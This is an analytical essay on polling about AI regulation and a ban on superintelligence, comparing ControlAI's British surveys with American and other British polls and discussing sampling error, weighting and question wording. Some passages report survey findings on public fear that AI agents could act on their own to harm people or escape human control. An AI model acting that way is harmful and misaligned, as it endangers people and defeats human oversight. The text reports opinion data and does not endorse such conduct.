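Many people choose a neutral answer when a poll offers one. Dreksler and colleagues use as a warning an Office for National Statistics survey of British adults, in which 28% thought AI had more risks than benefits, 14% thought it had more benefits than risks and 43% thought the two were equal. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) reports similar reticence about products people can try for themselves. When asked in December 2025 whether they were confident that AI tools produce accurate results, 24% of British adults were neither confident nor unconfident and 5% didn't know.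 Another 10% had never heard of ChatGPT or any of its main rivals, a share that rose to 23% among those aged 65 and over.

So nearly two fifths of the public had no view on whether AI tools are accurate. Two years earlier, only 18% said "don't know" when asked about training runs, though probably no more people had a real view on those than on accuracy.

People's answers carry some information even when they have no settled view. According to one account from political science, people answer a survey question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, such as distrust of technology companies or a liking for safety rules. After a few weeks of public argument, other considerations, such as the cost to British firms, could come to mind and reduce the support ControlAI found.

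People can also sincerely hold an opinion that has no effect on how they vote. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, AI was the most important issue for fewer than 1% of Americans, and people were more concerned about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, though that ranking is now old. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A month later, its *Britons are concerned about AI* found that the public worried mainly about privacy and trust, and that half of them used AI every week.

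A rise in worry about AI does not show how people rank it against the health service or the cost of living. The closest figure in ControlAI's summaries is the 66% who in 2023 considered AI an important issue for public policy, but people can say that about many issues at once. An MP deciding whether to defy the party whip over superintelligence would want to know how many constituents would change their vote over it.

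### Who answered

ControlAI obtained its 60% for the ban from a sample of 2,344 adults. If YouGov had drawn them at random from the whole population, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level would be:

1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 2,344) ≈ 0.020

The margin of error is 2 points either way, which gives a range of 58% to 62%. If YouGov repeated the poll many times, about 95% of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true figure.

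Weighting usually widens the margin of error, because the answers of a few heavily weighted people count for more. For example, YouGov gave a margin of 3.9 points for its American poll, while the simple formula gives 2.9. A similar increase would take ControlAI's margin to about 2.6 points, which is still too small to cast doubt on a majority.

The margin-of-error formula accounts only for chance in who is sampled. If a phrase in the question alarms people, it will do so every time YouGov asks, so even a sample of a million would contain the same error. The same is true if the people on the panel differ from everyone else.

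Voting polls give an idea of how much these other errors add, because they can be checked against election results, unlike polls about banning superintelligence. The British Polling Council requires voting polls to warn that, judging by past general elections, a party's true support has a two in three chance of being within 2 points of the estimate. For a party on 30% in a random sample of 2,000, chance alone would put two thirds of estimates within 1 point of its true support, so actual errors have been about twice that size.

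People sign up for YouGov's panel themselves, whereas Verian recruits only from a controlled sample of addresses in the Royal Mail's database, so nobody can volunteer. Verian argues that its method costs more but usually produces better samples than a panel any adult can join. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the reasoning is standard. Among the AI studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had details, 18% used random samples of this type, while 43% recruited people online without any quotas or adjustments. YouGov's weighted panel falls between these two methods.

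Randomly selected samples are imperfect too. Only 24% of the people Verian invited to its December 2025 poll took part. Non-voters made up 27% of participants, so Verian weighted them up to 46% to match the population.

Non-voters seem to have been the least enthusiastic about ControlAI's treaty in 2023, so how well the polls represent them affects the results. Weighting can correct their share of a sample, but the non-voters who join survey panels may still differ from those who would never join one. If those who would never join care even less about AI policy, ControlAI's figures are too high. Panel members may also be more at ease with technology than other people, which would make the figures too low.

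In March 2026 the Bible Society retracted a report based on a survey that YouGov ran in 2024, between ControlAI's two British polls. The report had found that monthly churchgoing among 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 4% in 2018 to 16% in 2024, but YouGov had failed to switch on its anti-fraud checks, according to Religion News Service's *UK's Bible Society on the defensive after retracting report on revival* (2026). The society had repeatedly asked YouGov whether the data were sound, and YouGov had assured it that they were, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. Critics had doubted the result largely because other surveys contradicted it. The Pew Research Center noted that the British Social Attitudes survey, which uses random samples, put churchgoing among 18- to 34-year-olds at 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024.

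There is no sign that the same failure affected ControlAI's polls, and they would have been less vulnerable to it. According to YouGov's *Conclusions of investigation into 2024 Bible Society study*, the church survey used an unusually complex sample that focused on young people from ethnic minorities, and fraudulent respondents tend to distort results more in groups that are hard to reach. Fraudulent respondents also distort estimates of rare behaviour much more than estimates of common opinions. If 5% of a sample were fraudsters who said yes to everything, a true figure of 4% would rise to about 9%, while a true figure of 60% would rise to 62%.

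## Do other polls find the same?

Other surveys helped expose the error in the Bible Society's churchgoing figures, and ControlAI's results can be checked the same way. Nobody else appears to have asked the British public about banning "smarter-than-human" AI, so the closest comparisons are American polls. In these, majorities support a ban when asked about it alone, but most people prefer strict rules or slower development when those are also options.

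### American questions like ControlAI's

AIPI asked Americans nearly the same questions in 2023. It found that 49% supported an international treaty banning "smarter-than-human" AI and 20% opposed it, while ControlAI found 60% support in Britain. Americans supported preventing AI from quickly reaching superhuman capabilities by 70% to 14%, close to the 74% support in Britain. TIME later cited AIPI polling in which 75% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported this.

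The American result on the treaty includes the share of people opposed, which ControlAI's summary doesn't give. About 31% of Americans took neither side. If the 40% of Britons who didn't support the treaty split in the same proportions, about 16% were opposed and 24% had no view. This is only a rough guess, but it suggests that supporters far outnumbered opponents in Britain too.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) has similar aims to ControlAI, so its polls are not an independent check on ControlAI's. In a press release about its first poll, *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes*, AIPI said the field needed an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and that it wanted to "pressure lawmakers to take action". In that poll, which YouGov carried out in July 2023, 64% of 1,001 American voters favoured licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced AI, and 13% were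 against. In ControlAI's British polling, 71% supported a licensing regime.

The same AIPI poll found that 65% would require developers to show that advanced models are safe before releasing them, and 11% would not. That 65% is well below the 87% of Britons who backed "a safety regime" in ControlAI's 2025 poll. The countries and dates differ, but the requirement in AIPI's question was also stricter, so the gap is a reason to doubt that all of the 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe.

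Support for safety rules is also high in polls by organisations with no campaign to promote. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reports that 86% of American adults would make AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. In the same poll, 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 and found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

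Two polls from September 2026 asked about superintelligence by name. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion, and 58% of respondents opposed companies building it. This is close to ControlAI's 60%, though ControlAI's summaries give no definition. But opposing companies building superintelligence is a weaker position than wanting to make building it a crime, and some respondents may have wanted governments to build it instead.

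The other poll was about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the polling firm Data for Progress found that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported it and 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. Data for Progress described the proposal as a temporary pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligent programs. Respondents had to accept or reject the two together, so the 68% may include people who wanted only a pause and can't be treated as support for the ban.

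### When "not yet" is an option

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, asked Americans about timing as well as approval. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for FLI between 29 September and 5 October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual meaning of superintelligence. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI quickly, perhaps within weeks, which may have alarmed some of them.

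Of these adults, 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and about another 34% wanted to wait until it was proven safe and controllable. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) adds the two groups to get its headline figure of 64%. On a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe.

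Most of the first group and many of the second would probably say yes to a plain question about prohibition. The total could then be close to ControlAI's 60%, although only half of those people wanted a permanent ban. The same may be true of the 58% in Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, which offered a similar definition.

For now, the difference between "never" and "not yet" has little practical effect, because no one has shown how to prove superintelligence safe. Miotti's position in 2025 was that nobody should pursue it until people know how to prove it safe. The two groups would disagree about whether to allow it if a regulator accepted a company's evidence of safety. A law with a route to approval would suit the "not yet" group better than an unconditional ban.

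In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked people to choose among four options for the pace of AI development. Of the respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. With a milder option available, only a minority chose even a temporary halt. But "powerful AI systems" covers more than superintelligence, so some people who chose slowing down might still support banning superintelligence.

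A CBS News poll earlier that month, reported in *Will AI harm humans?*, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. This mix of hope and fear helps explain why slowing down is popular, since it keeps the expected benefits that a halt would give up for a time.

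The answer options had a similar effect in 2023. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% of Americans in a Sentience Institute survey thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought its pace was fine and 2.5% thought it was too slow. In an AIPI poll that year, 72% favored slowing AI down, but the poll's reported results include no middle answer like "fine".

### A ban against strict rules

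AIPI's survey of June 2026 is the most direct test of whether people prefer a ban to other policies. It covered 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. In three forced-choice questions, AIPI paired a ban, mandatory safety standards and no regulation with one another. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the results:

| Choice offered | More popular option | Less popular option | Not sure |
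|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% | 13% |

Support for the ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative changed from no regulation to mandatory standards. Both questions described the ban in almost the same way, so the change in the alternative must explain most of the fall. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a wish for prohibition. It found a smaller effect for local data centres. A ban on building them had 57% support when the alternative was data centres with no special rules for AI, but 38% when the alternative included safety requirements and help for displaced workers.

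ControlAI's respondents apparently judged the ban without being offered alternatives. People asked that way may well compare a ban with doing nothing, and AIPI's figure for that comparison was 63%, close to ControlAI's 60%. The 60% is best understood as the share who found a ban acceptable. The share who would choose a ban over strict rules could be much smaller, and a minister deciding between the two would need to know that figure.

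AIPI's survey also shows how much support can differ between judging a statement alone and choosing between policies. Among the same voters, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. At least 61% must have agreed with that statement but not chosen the ban over standards. Those answers could be consistent, because the standards in the question included guardrails to stop AI from "evading human control", and a respondent could believe that the standards would achieve the same thing.

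This is also the main reason not to apply the 21% directly to ControlAI's ban. AIPI told respondents that the standards would protect against bioweapons and loss of control, but it named no danger that a ban would prevent. ControlAI would argue that nobody knows how to build guardrails that could control a superintelligence, and that the question therefore offered voters something that doesn't exist. Respondents who heard that argument first might have chosen differently.

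AIPI's ban was also much broader than ControlAI's. It would have made it illegal "for the time being" to build any AI more powerful than existing systems, including the next version of an ordinary chatbot. A ban on "smarter-than-human" AI would leave more room for useful products and might poll better against standards. But AIPI's ban was temporary, which probably made it more attractive than a permanent one.

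The American voters also had to choose between policies that a real law could combine. ControlAI proposes licences, testing and a ban together, and Parliament could pass all three. The Americans were also answering in a different country, about 17 months after ControlAI's last British poll. AIPI has an interest in the result too, since its report promotes the idea that a majority wants safety standards as a middle position between an outright ban and no regulation.

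Democrats and Republicans differed more on the ban than on the standards. When the alternative was no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban, while 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose standards. AIPI reported that the widest partisan gap in the study was 11 points, but its tables show a 17-point gap on the ban.

### British polls by other organisations

The best British evidence on superintelligence outside ControlAI's polls comes from the research company Public First, which surveyed UK adults before the 2024 election campaign. Its report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), has a foreword from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours innovation. Public First described a superintelligence as an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Just over half of respondents (51%) thought trying to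 create one was a bad idea, 21% thought it was a good idea, and 60% called it dangerous. Two fifths had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build one.

The 51% is nine points lower than the support for a ban that ControlAI found at least seven months later, even though calling something a bad idea is a weaker position than supporting a law against it. The wording could explain the gap, or opinion could have changed between the two polls. But a pollster with a different sponsor still found more than twice as many people against creating superintelligence as for it, so the public's unease is not just a product of ControlAI's ban question.

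Dupont and colleagues also tested several policies similar to ControlAI's, and let respondents say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later. Support for acting at once was consistently lower than in ControlAI's polls:

| Policy | Public First, 2024 | ControlAI's nearest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI companies liable for harm | 70% | 82% (2025) |
| International body to monitor AI | 68% | 78% (2023) |
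| Track data centres or advanced chips | 63% | 76% (2025) |

The differences are 10 to 13 points. The "later" option is a likely cause, because ControlAI's questions seem to have given people who wanted a policy eventually no answer except support. All three policies still had comfortable majorities, but a ban on new AI research did not. Only 17% wanted one immediately and 40% thought it was a bad idea, though about half were open to one at some point. Such a ban would stop far more than superintelligence, so its unpopularity is weak evidence about support for ControlAI's proposal, but it does show that the British public did not support every restriction pollsters asked about.

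40% of Public First's respondents wanted to slow AI down, 35% wanted to keep to about the same pace and 10% wanted to speed it up. ControlAI found in 2023 that 57% wanted to slow it down, so the middle option seems to affect the results in Britain too.

Public First also asked about international competition, a topic missing from ControlAI's published results. People had to choose between staying at the frontier of AI and developing it responsibly, which would mean slower progress and a lead for rivals such as China. They were almost evenly split, with 43% choosing responsible development, 39% choosing the frontier and 18% unsure. Majority support for a national ban might therefore weaken if the ban meant falling behind China. This gives campaigners good reason to emphasise a treaty, although treaties have opponents too. After reading arguments for both sides, 55% of American voters in AIPI's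 2026 survey supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it.

The British survey with the strongest sample didn't ask about superintelligence. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the study, carried out for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in October and November 2024. NatCen, a social research organisation, recruited its panel from random samples. It invited 5,650 members and 3,513 took part, some by telephone.

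NatCen reports that 72% supported laws regulating the use of AI, and 58% thought an independent regulator should ensure its safe use. Dodds had told MPs that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if it were regulated, a slightly weaker claim. In ControlAI's poll two months later, a larger share, 74%, wanted to give AISI a regulator's powers. Some of the gap may reflect the sample, but NatCen's respondents could also prefer other bodies. Adults under 45 leaned towards oversight by companies, while those aged 55 and over favoured government or independent regulators.

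The British public has stayed cautious about AI in general since then. King's College London's *AI and the future of work* found in April 2026 that 41% of 2,000 people aged 16 and over were afraid of AI and 24% thought it was positive for humanity. It also found that 43% expected to use AI in future and 26% did not. People with these views would plausibly support limits on the most powerful systems but object to losing the tools they already have.

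### Fear of extinction

Other pollsters have often asked about human extinction, which ControlAI's published results don't cover. Their figures range from about a tenth of the public to three quarters, largely because their questions measure different things.

Questions about concern produce the highest numbers. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 75% of UK adults were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, though fewer (29%) were very concerned.

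Polls with blunter wording find considerably less concern. FLI cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. In September 2026, the month of Quinnipiac's poll, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about this, both below Quinnipiac's 73%. Unlike "the end of humanity", "threaten human survival" can include a disaster that most people live through.

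People can be concerned about an event without expecting it to happen. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be very concerned, and support a ban, just because everyone's life is at stake. When Public First asked Britons for a probability in 2024, 24% gave superintelligence more than a 10% chance of causing extinction within 100 years. That was 10 points more than for an asteroid and 10 points fewer than for climate change.

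YouGov came closer to asking about likelihood on 10 September 2026, when its daily question was whether the end of all human life through AI was a realistic prospect. But respondents could call a 5% chance "realistic" or reserve the word for something they expected to happen.

Answers about likelihood can also be hard to reconcile. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes a survey of 1,770 adults that YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025. A majority thought it likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, but 61% also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so more than a tenth of respondents must have considered both likely. Many people probably had not thought the two questions through, although both outcomes could occur together, since a fairly stupid AI in charge of weapons could do terrible damage.

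People rarely link AI with extinction unless pollsters suggest it. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without offering a list. It estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI, about as many as would name natural disasters. Around the time of the Bletchley Park summit, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that when AI came up, 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival and 50% thought first of everyday effects such as jobs. Both results predate the warnings of September 2026, and the shares may be higher now.

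Extinction does not stand out as a reason to oppose superintelligence either. In FLI's survey, 66% considered it a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, 66% said the same of AI becoming impossible to control, and 65% of power being concentrated in whoever created it. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. ControlAI's campaign warns mainly about AI agents acting on their own, so many of its potential supporters may want a ban for other reasons.
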